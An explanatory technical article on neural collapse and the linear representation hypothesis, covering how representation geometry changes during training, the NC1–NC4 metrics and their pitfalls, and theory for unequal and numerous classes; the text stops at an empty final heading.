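# Neural collapse and the linear representation hypothesis: how representations become organised during training

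## What do the two hypotheses say, and what could "sharpen" or "flatten" mean?

Neural collapse and the linear representation hypothesis both describe the geometry of a neural network's internal representations. Neural collapse concerns networks that sort inputs into classes. If training goes on long enough, all the examples of a class end up at nearly one point inside the network, and the points for different classes end up evenly spaced. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts such as gender, plurality or truth as directions, so that a step along one direction changes one concept. The name "neural collapse" comes from 2020 work on image classifiers. The idea of concepts as directions goes back at least to word vectors in 2013 and took its present form in 2022.

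### A small classifier

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as setting negative entries to zero. For example, a classifier might sort photographs into ten classes, including cat, dog and truck. Given a photograph of a cat, the layer just before the output might produce 512 numbers. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, and that point is the photograph's representation at that layer. Distances, angles and averages work in this space as they do in two dimensions.

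The readout is the final linear map, from representation to output scores. It has one row of weights per class, and the score for "cat" is the dot product of the representation with the cat row, plus a constant. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the only classes are cat, dog and truck, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training compares these with a one-hot label, which puts all the probability on the correct class, here "cat", and doesn't encode that a cat is more like a dog than like a truck. The usual penalty, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, which is 0.41 in this example.

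The network already classifies this photograph correctly, since "cat" has the highest score, but the loss is still well above zero. Doubling all three scores would cut it to 0.14. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss after the network classifies every training example correctly. Training beyond that point is called the terminal phase, and neural collapse sets in during this phase.

When all the training photographs are put through the network, the representations of the cats form a cloud whose average is the class mean for "cat". The cloud's covariance matrix summarises its shape by recording how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of that matrix are the cloud's perpendicular axes, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue, while a round one has equal eigenvalues. For labelled data, the total covariance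 splits exactly into a within-class part (the scatter of examples around their class mean) and a between-class part (the scatter of class means around the overall mean). To track how these change during training, researchers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, and run the same inputs through each copy.

### The same picture for a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. This is also classification, and the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1. The readout is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of a token as proportional to the exponential of the dot product between the context's representation and that token's row. The class mean for the comma,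 for example, is the average representation of every context followed by a comma.

An important difference from the photographs is that the same text can appear with different one-hot labels, which keeps the loss above zero. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, give the example of "Once upon a time", which opens more than half of the texts in TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories. A comma comes next in only about three-quarters of those cases, so the best a model can do is give the comma a probability of 0.75. Its average loss there cannot drop below about 0.56, however long it trains.

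### Two claims with different origins

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven standard datasets with three types of network. They kept the best model for each pairing of dataset and network type and followed it far past the point where it fitted its training data. They reported that representations converge on their class means, that the class means, after subtracting the overall mean, converge on a simplex frame, that the readout rows line up with those means, and that the network ends up choosing the nearest class mean. A simplex frame is a set of K vectors of equal length in which every pair has cosine −1/(K−1). Three classes make an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron; with ten, every pair is about 96 degrees apart. This is the widest equal spacing that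 K centred vectors allow. Kothapalli (2022) stresses in the review *Neural Collapse* that ordinary classifiers reach this arrangement without any explicit constraint forcing it. The claim could easily have been false, since clusters might have stopped tightening once the training error reached zero, or the class mean for cats might have settled nearer to the mean for dogs than to the mean for trucks.

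The other line of work began with words. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a network to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, with no labels for which words were plural or feminine. The network learned a vector for each word, and the offset from "apple" to "apples" was close to the offset from "car" to "cars". Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point very close to "queen". The method correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

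Forty percent is a striking score for a by-product, but it still means most answers were wrong, and later results were less favourable. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy tests but scored below 30% on a larger benchmark.

The modern phrasing comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that a representation breaks down into separately understandable features and that each feature has its own direction. The representation is then the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A feature may be a very complicated function of the input, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Lee and colleagues' search found five papers using the phrase up to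 the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The phrase now covers several claims of different strength, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family".

Neural collapse is a claim about convergence as training continues, which a single checkpoint cannot show. By contrast, researchers usually test the linear representation hypothesis on a finished model, for instance with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a concept from the representation. One exception is work described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, that applied probes to intermediate checkpoints and found that concepts related to trustworthiness were linearly separable early in pretraining.

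Another difference is that neural collapse concerns labels, the categories that the loss function rewards the network for telling apart, while the linear representation hypothesis concerns concepts, which may never have been labels. The 2013 network's only targets were words, so gender was not one of its labels. In the photograph classifier, whether a cat is black or white is a concept but not a label. If that network collapsed completely, the representation just before the readout would contain no information about the cat's colour, at least for the photographs it trained on.

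### Three things that can sharpen

People who study training often ask whether representations "sharpen" or "flatten" as it goes on. The words fit at least three measurements.

One sense of "sharpen" is that clusters tighten, as in neural collapse, where the within-class covariance shrinks relative to the between-class covariance. For language models, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) groups tokens into broad categories and computes what fraction of the total variance lies between categories, between the tokens of a category, and among the different contexts of a single token. A larger between-category share means that the categories stand out more clearly.

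Variance can concentrate in fewer dimensions. Measuring this requires only the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, not labels. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get proportions p, then computes the effective rank, exp(−Σ p ln p). Four dimensions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one dimension has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank drops to about 2.6. The paper also tracks how steeply the eigenvalues fall from largest to smallest; a steeper fall means more concentration.

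A concept's direction can become the same across contexts. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses images of squares and circles that are either red or blue. Subtracting the mean representation of red circles from that of red squares gives the direction of "shape" among red things, and the same subtraction for blue ones gives the direction among blue things. The cosine between the two directions is the parallelism score, which Yang and colleagues call abstraction. The score is 1 when both colours share a single shape direction, as the linear representation hypothesis requires for this concept, and 0 when the two directions are orthogonal.

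These measurements can vary independently. If a network sorts the coloured shapes into four classes and collapses completely, the four class means sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The shape direction for red runs along one edge and the shape direction for blue runs along the opposite edge. Opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are perpendicular, so the parallelism score is 0 even though the clusters are as tight as possible. If the means instead sat at the corners of a square, with shape along one side and colour along the other, the score would be 1 even if the clusters were loose and overlapping.

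Effective rank and tightness can also give opposite results. If the class means start almost on a line and then spread into the tetrahedron, the effective rank rises towards 3 while the clusters tighten, so the representation has flattened by effective rank but sharpened by tightness.

These quantities also don't have to move steadily in one direction, so a statement that representations "sharpen" is incomplete unless it names the quantity. Abrahao studied Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. The between-category share peaked within the first thousand training steps, fell, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. In Pythia and OLMo, another open family, Li and colleagues found that the effective rank dropped, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. The loss fell more or less steadily in both studies. In a small image network that Yang and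 colleagues trained on coloured shapes, the parallelism score rose and fell during training and levelled off well short of 1.

### Why it matters for probes and monitors

Many tools for inspecting and controlling models rely on the existence of concept directions. For example, a monitor may use a linear probe to flag deceptive text, and steering adds a concept direction to a representation to change the output. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the papers they surveyed treat the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption that justifies such methods, rather than as something to test.

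The parallelism score affects how well a probe works on new kinds of input. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate for a shape probe trained only on red examples and tested on blue ones. Suppose the blue squares and blue circles have means four standard deviations apart, measured against the noise along the probe. With everything else unchanged, the probe misclassifies about 2% of the blue examples at a score of 1 and 16% at 0.5, and it does no better than chance at 0. A probe can therefore be accurate on the kind of data it was trained on and fail on another kind. In Gemma 4, an open model from Google, Yang and colleagues raised the score for 18 bilingual concepts by removing a nonlinear step just before the representation they measured. Average probe accuracy rose by about one percentage point, a small but visible effect in a real language model.

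*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from limited data may be contaminated by other factors that occur alongside the concept. For example, if the deceptive texts in a training set are also longer than the others, the "deception" direction will partly measure length.

Abrahao suggests that mid-training and final checkpoints are not interchangeable for any tool that relies on category structure, because the between-category share differs so much between them. He offers this as a prediction to test. If it holds, a developer who validates a probe halfway through training would have to validate it again at the end.

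## What exactly does neural collapse predict, and how is it measured?

Neural collapse consists of four predictions about the layer just before the readout. Papyan and colleagues labelled them NC1 to NC4.

Take a training set with the same number of examples in each of K classes. Let h be an example's representation, μₖ the class mean for class k, and μ the average of all the class means. The centred class mean is mₖ = μₖ − μ. The readout gives class k the score wₖ·h + bₖ. The within-class covariance Cw is the average of (h − μₖ)(h − μₖ)ᵀ over all examples, and the between-class covariance Cb is the average of mₖmₖᵀ over the classes. As training continues:

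- NC1, variability collapse: Cw → 0, so each representation converges on its class mean.
- NC2, simplex frame: the lengths ‖mₖ‖ become equal, and the cosine between mⱼ and mₖ tends to −1/(K−1) for every pair of different classes.
- NC3, self-duality: W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0. Here W stacks the readout rows, M stacks the centred class means in the same order, and the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each readout row ends up pointing the same way as its class mean.
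- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean is closest to h.

NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the readout fits the representations well. Papyan and colleagues proved this for two kinds of readout. The simpler proof uses the readout that minimises squared error on fixed representations, W = M(Cw + Cb)⁺/K. Here ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix along the directions where it is non-zero and gives zero along the rest. Under NC1, Cw is zero, and since Cb = MᵀM/K, the readout becomes M(MᵀM)⁺. Under NC2, the class means vary equally in every direction they span, so the readout is a constant multiple of M, as NC3 predicts.

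For NC4, expand the squared distance from h to a class mean:

‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2mₖ·(h − μ) + ‖mₖ‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and NC2 implies that the last term is too. The nearest mean therefore belongs to the class with the largest mₖ·(h − μ), which is also the class with the highest score. The second proof covers the maximum-margin readout that cross-entropy training approaches when a linear readout can separate the classes.

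So if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, NC3 and NC4 add little evidence. But NC3 and NC4 don't imply NC1 and NC2, because a readout whose rows are proportional to the class means, with suitable constants bₖ, agrees with the nearest-mean rule on every input, however wide the clusters are.

### The simplex frame

With three classes, the vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2) form a simplex frame. Each has length 1, and every pair has a dot product of −1/2, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. With four classes, the vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) form a simplex frame when each is divided by √3. Every pair then has a dot product of −1/3, which corresponds to an angle of about 109.5 degrees.

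The three vectors fit in a plane, the four need three dimensions, and in general a frame of K vectors needs at least K−1. To see why, suppose that a weighted sum of the K unit vectors, with weights a₁ to a_K, equals zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with the jth vector gives aⱼ − (S − aⱼ)/(K−1) = 0, where S is the sum of the weights. So aⱼ = S/K for every j, which means the weights are all equal. The only linear relation among the vectors is therefore that they add up to zero, so any K−1 of them are linearly independent and need K−1 dimensions.

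In the ten-class photograph classifier, the frame fills nine of the 512 dimensions, and after a complete collapse nothing varies in the other 503.

### Measuring each property

The table gives the usual measurements. All of them are zero at full collapse.

| Property | Measurement | What would count against collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | tr(Cw Cb⁺)/K, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries | It stays near its value at initialisation, or rises late in training |
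| NC1 | Class-distance normalised variance: (sⱼ² + sₖ²) / (2‖μⱼ − μₖ‖²), averaged over pairs of classes, where s² is the mean squared distance of a class's examples from their mean | About 1 or more: examples lie as far from their own mean as the means lie from each other |
| NC2, lengths | Standard deviation of the lengths ‖mₖ‖, divided by their average | Some classes keep much longer means than others |
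| NC2, angles | Standard deviation of the pairwise cosines; average distance of each cosine from −1/(K−1) | The spread is no smaller than for random vectors in the same number of dimensions |
| NC3 | Squared norm of W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ | About 2, the value for unrelated matrices |
| NC4 | Share of examples on which the readout and the nearest-mean rule disagree | A disagreement rate that levels off well above zero |

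No real network reaches zero on these metrics, and researchers have no agreed threshold for calling a network collapsed, which *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as a gap in the literature. In its experiments, the smallest values for NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 got about ten times lower, so a single threshold for all three would make little sense. The paper instead places each network between two reference points, the value at initialisation and the lowest value in any of the paper's runs. This allows comparisons within a study but not between studies.

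NC1 as stated, Cw → 0, depends on the scale of the representations. If every representation shrinks to half its length, Cw falls to a quarter of its value, but the classes overlap as much as before. Both NC1 measurements in the table avoid this by comparing the within-class spread with the distances between classes. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) notes that this relative version follows from the original only if the class means also stay well apart, as NC2 requires. It also defines a weaker property, which requires only that the nearest-mean rule classifies examples accurately.

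Class-distance normalised variance comes from *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), which found that it behaved essentially the same as the trace measurement in the image classifiers it tested. It also takes less computation, and *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends it for wide networks because it needs no pseudoinverse and the computation grows only in proportion to the width. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses a third formula, tr(Cw)/tr(Cb).

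The three measurements can give very different results. Suppose three class means form an equilateral triangle in a horizontal plane, each at distance 1 from the centre. Within each class, the examples have a variance of 0.01 along each horizontal direction and 1 along the vertical. The trace measurement is then 0.013, which looks like almost complete collapse. The class-distance version is 0.34, and tr(Cw)/tr(Cb) is 1.02, so by that formula there is slightly more variance within classes than between them.

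The pseudoinverse causes the difference. The class means don't vary vertically, so Cb⁺ is zero in that direction and the vertical spread adds nothing to the trace. This is reasonable for predicting classification errors, since a readout aligned with the class means is unaffected by vertical variation. But a linear probe could still recover a concept from the vertical direction, such as the cat's colour. A trace near zero therefore doesn't show that the representation has lost all information except the label.

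Less conventional measurements can move in the opposite direction from the standard ones. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports on fully connected networks, with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each, that collapsed by the standard measurements. At the last hidden layer, the trace measurement fell by two to three orders of magnitude, and disagreement with the nearest-mean rule fell from roughly 0.9 to below 0.001. Over the same checkpoints, a topological measure of within-class variability rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72. Its rank correlation with the trace measurement was about −0.9 in three of four cases and −0.21 in the other. This doesn't refute NC1, which is a claim about covariance.

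NC2 and NC3 can also be measured in more than one way. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, rotate a standard simplex frame until it fits the class means as closely as possible. They use the rotated frame to set the readout during training, but its remaining distance from the class means would also serve as a single score for NC2. For NC3, Wu and Papyan take the cosine between each readout row and its class mean, and also track how much those cosines vary across classes. Low variation alone is weak evidence of alignment, because the variation would also be low if every row had a cosine of 0.2 with its class mean.

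### Why the average cosine is not evidence

It is tempting to test NC2 by averaging all the pairwise cosines and checking whether the result is close to −1/(K−1). Abrahao proves that this test is empty. The centred means add up to zero by construction, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. Expanding it gives

Σₖ ‖mₖ‖² + Σ mⱼ·mₖ = 0

where the second sum runs over all K(K−1) ordered pairs of different classes. If every mₖ has the same length r, the first sum is Kr² and each dot product is r² times a cosine. Dividing by r²K(K−1) shows that the average cosine is exactly −1/(K−1). The proof uses nothing about the network, the data or the training.

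For example, the vectors from the centre of a square to its corners have a cosine of 0 for each of the four neighbouring pairs and −1 for each of the two opposite pairs. The average is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron, but the standard deviation is 0.47 for the square and 0 for the tetrahedron. For the red and blue shapes described earlier, the square had a parallelism score of 1 and the tetrahedron a score of 0. So the average cosine can't distinguish the arrangement that neural collapse predicts (the tetrahedron) from the one that the linear representation hypothesis requires (the square), but the standard deviation can.

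Abrahao made this mistake himself in an earlier version of his paper. He grouped tokens into ten categories, found an average cosine of about −0.10 against an ideal of −0.111, and presented this as an emerging simplex frame. But random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better. He withdrew that version before review.

The measurement in the table avoids this problem because it averages each cosine's absolute distance from −1/(K−1), so deviations in opposite directions can't cancel. For the square, it is 0.44. If the classes are unequal in size and a researcher centres on the average over all examples, a weighted form of the identity holds exactly, while the plain average of the cosines is only approximately −1/(K−1) and is no better as evidence.

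### False trends and false clusters

Class-distance normalised variance divides one squared length by another, so doubling every representation leaves it unchanged. Wu and Papyan divide by the squared distance between the means a second time, to give more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to tell apart. Doubling every representation therefore cuts their version to a quarter, although the clusters overlap as much as before. This matters when comparing models of different widths, since vectors with more entries tend to be longer.

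Abrahao's earlier version also used this variant. It reported that within-category variance improved 145-fold from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, and that the models' order on this measure exactly matched their order on text prediction. He now attributes a factor of 64 to width alone, the square of the ratio between 4,096 and 512 dimensions. The unitless variant showed a flat or slightly reversed trend. His control, which grouped tokens by part of speech instead of by a clustering algorithm, showed the same false trend because it used the same metric. Wu and Papyan's models range from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, so if their measurement falls with width, it needs the same check.

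K-means, a standard algorithm that looks for compact groups, can also make data without clusters look clustered. Suppose 1,000 points come from a single bell curve with variance 1. If k-means is set to find two groups, it will split the curve near its middle. Each half has a variance of 0.36 and their means are 1.6 apart, which gives a class-distance normalised variance of 0.14. If we instead split the points into two groups at random, the group means typically differ by only about 0.06, and the value is around 250, more than a thousand times higher.

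Comparing learned clusters with shuffled ones is therefore a poor test. A better test is to run the same clustering on random points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real data. In Abrahao's language models, shuffling made the clusters 20 to 31 times worse for about 500 frequent tokens, and 703 to 865 times worse for the full vocabulary. For the random points, which contain no linguistic structure, the same ratios were 12 to 25 and 458 to 769. The real clusters were better than the random ones by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75.

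That factor is a lower bound because real clusters stretch the data along the directions that separate them, and the random cloud has the same stretching. The test therefore subtracts some real structure along with the spurious structure. The problem is smaller for labelled photographs, where the labels fix the groups before anyone looks at the representations, and most serious for language models, where researchers often have to find the categories first.

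### More classes than dimensions

A simplex frame for K classes exists only if K ≤ d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions. *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Lu and Steinerberger, 2020) proved that, in that case, the frame minimises the loss over representations of fixed length. Many networks, including language models, have far more than d + 1 classes. A face-recognition network, for example, may have to tell apart more than 85,000 people using 512 dimensions. NC1, NC3 and NC4 still make sense for these networks, but NC2 needs a new definition of "evenly spaced".

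*Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the centred class means spread out on a sphere like equal electric charges, until their total repulsion is as small as possible. The repulsion between two unit vectors can be defined as minus the logarithm of the distance between them. The arrangement with the least repulsion, called hyperspherical uniformity, is the simplex frame whenever that exists. When there are twice as many classes as dimensions (K = 2d), it is a pair of opposite points on each axis. When Liu and colleagues trained networks with two-dimensional representations on handwritten digits, three classes formed a triangle and ten spread out evenly around a circle.

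Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, suggest a Grassmannian frame, a set of unit vectors in which the largest absolute cosine between any two is as small as possible. For K vectors in d dimensions, that cosine cannot be lower than the Welch bound, √((K−d)/(d(K−1))). For 50,000 classes in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.036, so that many nearly perpendicular directions could in principle fit.

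However, the theorem that Gao and colleagues prove concerns minimising the largest signed cosine, which can give a different shape. For four classes in a plane, this gives a square. Minimising the largest absolute cosine gives four lines 45 degrees apart instead, because opposite corners of a square have an absolute cosine of 1, the maximum. The signed version is the appropriate one for a classifier, since two classes are easiest to tell apart when their means point in opposite directions.

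In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) derive a third definition from the loss. They divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, and let the temperature shrink towards zero. The best readout is then a "softmax code". Each class's row lies some distance from the region spanned by all the other rows (their convex hull), and a softmax code makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 100 classes of images with representations cut down to ten dimensions. At low temperatures, the within-class measurement went to zero, the readout aligned with the class means, and the smallest distance approached its optimum. Wu and Papyan object that shrinking the representation only simulates a large number of classes, and leaves out the unequal token frequencies and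 ambiguous contexts of real language.

The optimal shape need not be unique. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) shows that the softmax codes for K between d + 2 and 2d are exactly the arrangements in which no two vectors form an acute angle. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus an opposite pair at right angles to it, or two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes. A low enough temperature favours the tetrahedron and the pair, and a high enough one favours the triangles. In the two triangles, some cosines are −1/2 and others are 0. The theory therefore predicts unequal cosines here, although they would be evidence against collapse when a simplex frame is possible.

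This makes the generalised claim harder to test. Jiang and colleagues give exact optima only for special cases, and only upper and lower bounds for large K. Testing is also harder because randomly initialised readout rows already point in uniformly distributed directions, as Liu and colleagues show. In their network for 100 classes of images, the repulsion among the rows was close to its minimum before training. As K grows with d fixed, the optimal arrangement also tends towards a uniform distribution. A language model whose readout rows look evenly spread may therefore have learned nothing about spacing, unless its score is clearly better than the untrained model's.

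With fewer dimensions, which class goes where also matters. In a simplex frame every pair of classes is equally far apart, so swapping the labels "dog" and "truck" changes nothing. In a square, each class has two neighbours and one opposite. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional representations on photographs of cars, cats, dogs and trucks, and in all five runs cat and dog ended up next to each other. When they fixed the readout so that cat and dog were opposite, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements. Since the labels were one-hot, the network must have learned the resemblance between cats and dogs from the photographs.

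## Why do classifiers collapse, and how completely?

The standard explanation of neural collapse uses a simplified model in which collapse minimizes the training loss. Real classifiers come close to collapse on their training data but never reach it completely, and they are much further from it on new data.

### A classifier with free representations

The lower layers of a large network are flexible enough to map its training examples to almost any set of representations. The unconstrained features model removes the remaining limits. It drops the input and every layer below the readout, and treats each example's representation as a list of numbers that training can set directly. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) acknowledges that the model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set", because the representations exist only for the training examples.

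Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study a version that is close to ordinary practice. It uses cross-entropy loss and weight decay, a penalty on squared size that keeps weights small. With n examples in each of K classes, training minimises

(1/Kn) Σ CE(Whₖᵢ + b, k) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ‖hₖᵢ‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

where hₖᵢ is the representation of the ith example of class k, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the λs set the strength of each penalty. Without the penalties there would be no optimum, since training could keep lowering the loss by scaling up the scores.

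In a real network, weight decay applies to the weights of all the layers, not to the representations. Zhu and colleagues justify applying it to the representations instead by arguing that small weights also keep the representations short when the inputs are bounded in size.

### Why the optimum is a simplex frame

Zhu and colleagues prove that every optimum of this model is a simplex frame with no within-class spread if the representation has at least K dimensions. We can derive the same arrangement with a shorter argument, by finding a lower bound on the objective and then determining what attains it. We can ignore the constants b because they cancel when we average the score gaps below.

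Suppose that the cats in the training set have different representations. Replace each one with the class mean μₖ. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the representation, so the loss at the mean is no higher than the cats' average loss was. The penalty falls, because

Σᵢ ‖hₖᵢ‖² = n‖μₖ‖² + Σᵢ ‖hₖᵢ − μₖ‖²

and the replacement removes the last term. Any spread within a class therefore makes the objective higher than it needs to be. This gives NC1.

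The next question is how the classes should be arranged. The loss on class k is log(1 + Σ exp(−gₖⱼ)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes j and gₖⱼ = (wₖ − wⱼ)·μₖ is the gap between the correct score and the score for class j. Since the exponential is convex, for a given average gap the sum is smallest when all the gaps are equal. The same reasoning applies across classes, so if g is the average of all the gaps, the average loss is at least log(1 + (K−1)e⁻ᵍ).

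Large gaps require long vectors. Write w̄ for the average readout row and U for the matrix that stacks the class means. Averaging the gaps gives

g = Σₖ (wₖ − w̄)·μₖ / (K−1) ≤ ‖W‖‖U‖ / (K−1)

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only if w̄ is zero and every class mean is the same positive multiple of its readout row, which gives NC3. The penalties on W and the representations add up to at least γ‖W‖‖U‖, where γ = √(nλ_Wλ_H). The whole objective is therefore at least

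log(1 + (K−1)e⁻ᵍ) + γ(K−1)g

An arrangement that attains this bound has equal gaps, and its class means are proportional to its readout rows. Together, these properties imply that every pair of readout rows has the same dot product, a. The rows also sum to zero, so taking the dot product of their sum with wₖ gives ‖wₖ‖² + (K−1)a = 0. All the rows therefore have the same length and the cosine between any two is −1/(K−1), so they form the simplex frame of NC2.

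Minimising the bound over g also fixes the frame's size, because each wrong class has a probability of exactly γ at the optimum. With ten classes and γ = 0.001, the correct class gets 0.991 and its score is about 6.9 above the others. Weaker weight decay gives a larger frame of the same shape. If γ reaches 1/K, the best solution is to set every representation and readout row to zero, which leaves the classifier unable to distinguish the classes.

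The square and the tetrahedron from the previous sections show how equal gaps lower the loss. Suppose four classes have readout rows equal to their class means, with squared length 5. In the tetrahedron, the correct class's score is 6.67 above each of the others. In the square, it is 5 above two of them and 10 above the third. The average gap is the same, but the loss is 0.0038 for the tetrahedron and 0.0134 for the square, because the two small gaps raise the loss more than the large one lowers it. Training on four separate one-hot labels therefore favours the tetrahedron, which has a parallelism score of 0.

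The result also depends on measuring size by squared length. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analyse almost the same model in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, with limits on the average squared lengths instead of penalties. They prove that neural collapse does not emerge if the limit on the representations uses a different norm, such as the sum of absolute values.

### Whether training finds the optimum

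The objective isn't convex, because it multiplies W by the representations, so gradient descent could get stuck at a poor solution. Zhu and colleagues rule this out for the model when the representation has more than K dimensions. They prove that every point where the gradient is zero is either a global optimum or a saddle with a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

Their proof rewrites the problem in terms of the scores alone, which makes it convex. The smallest regularisation penalty for a given matrix of scores Z = WH, where H stacks the representations, is √(λ_Wλ_H) times the sum of the singular values of Z. The K readout rows span at most K dimensions, so a representation space with more than K dimensions has an unused direction. At a stationary point that isn't optimal, moving the readout and the representations together into that direction lowers the loss. These points are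 therefore saddles, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from a random start almost surely escapes them.

As a check on real networks, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). All three optimisers they tried, SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, led to collapse within 200 epochs (passes through the data). Zhu and colleagues concluded that collapse comes from the loss and the network's flexibility more than from the optimiser. This conclusion is broad for evidence from one architecture and two fairly easy datasets, and the 2026 paper *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* argues against it.

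Explicit weight decay may not be essential either. Kothapalli reviews a proof by Ji and colleagues that, with cross-entropy and no penalty, the representations and readout grow without limit while their direction approaches a solution of a maximum-margin problem. The collapsed arrangement has the widest margin in that problem.

How completely a classifier collapses can also depend on its initial values. Kothapalli describes simulations using squared-error loss without a penalty, in which small initial values led to nearly perfect collapse, while larger ones left deviations orders of magnitude greater. The theory for that case covered only the early part of training.

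### Unequal classes

The argument for the simplex frame treats all classes alike, which is reasonable only if they have the same number of examples. In real datasets, class sizes often differ. Fang and colleagues cite a collection of scene photographs whose largest categories are about eight times the size of its smallest, and a set of part-of-speech labels where the ratio exceeds 100.

Fang and colleagues divided the classes into a majority group with n_A examples each and a minority group with n_B each, and solved the model numerically as the ratio R = n_A/n_B grew. The examples of each class still collapsed to a point, but the readout rows of the minority classes drew closer together, and beyond a finite ratio they became identical. They call this minority collapse. For any given input, a network in this state assigns equal probability to all the minority classes, so it can't classify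 all its training data correctly and never reaches the terminal phase.

The penalised model shows why the threshold is finite. Suppose that two minority classes share a readout row and that all their examples share a representation. Move the two rows apart by ε in opposite directions along an unused dimension, and move the two sets of examples apart by δ in the same way. For each of the 2n_B examples, the correct score rises by εδ and the other class's score falls by εδ. With N examples in total, the average loss falls by about 2n_Bεδ/N. The penalties rise by λ_Wε² + n_Bλ_Hδ², which is at least 2εδ√(n_Bλ_Wλ_H). Separating the classes therefore lowers the objective only if

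√n_B / N > √(λ_Wλ_H)

Because the problem has a convex form, a larger move wouldn't help where a small one doesn't. With seven majority classes of 5,000 examples and three minority classes, the left side drops from 0.0014 at R = 1 to 0.0002 at R = 100. Fang and colleagues' limits on length change the threshold but not the trade-off.

They proved only that the differences between the minority rows tend to zero as R tends to infinity, which is weaker than what their simulations suggest. Much as predicted, the angles between the minority rows fell to zero at large ratios in VGG and ResNet networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). For a 13-layer VGG network, the model closely predicted the transition point at two strengths of weight decay.

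In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the minority classes at five or six examples each and added majority examples. At R = 1,000, test accuracy on the minority classes had fallen, even though their training data were no worse. The inequality explains this, because adding majority examples raises N, which reduces the benefit of separating the minority classes.

As weight decay approaches zero, the threshold disappears and the classes stay distinct at any ratio. Thrampoulidis and colleagues characterised the arrangement in this limit and named it SELI (simplex-encoded-labels interpolation). Up to a common scale, every example scores 1 − 1/K for its own class and −1/K for each of the others, regardless of class size. Splitting the singular value decomposition of this score matrix, Z = PΛQᵀ, evenly gives the readout PΛ^½ and the representations Λ^½Qᵀ.

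For equal classes this gives the simplex frame. For two majority and two minority classes with R = 100, the minority rows are 56 degrees apart and the majority rows are 118 degrees apart, compared with 109.5 degrees for every pair in a tetrahedron. The majority rows are also about 1.7 times as long as the minority rows. The theory therefore predicts unequal angles in a classifier trained on unequal classes.

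### Deep networks with real inputs

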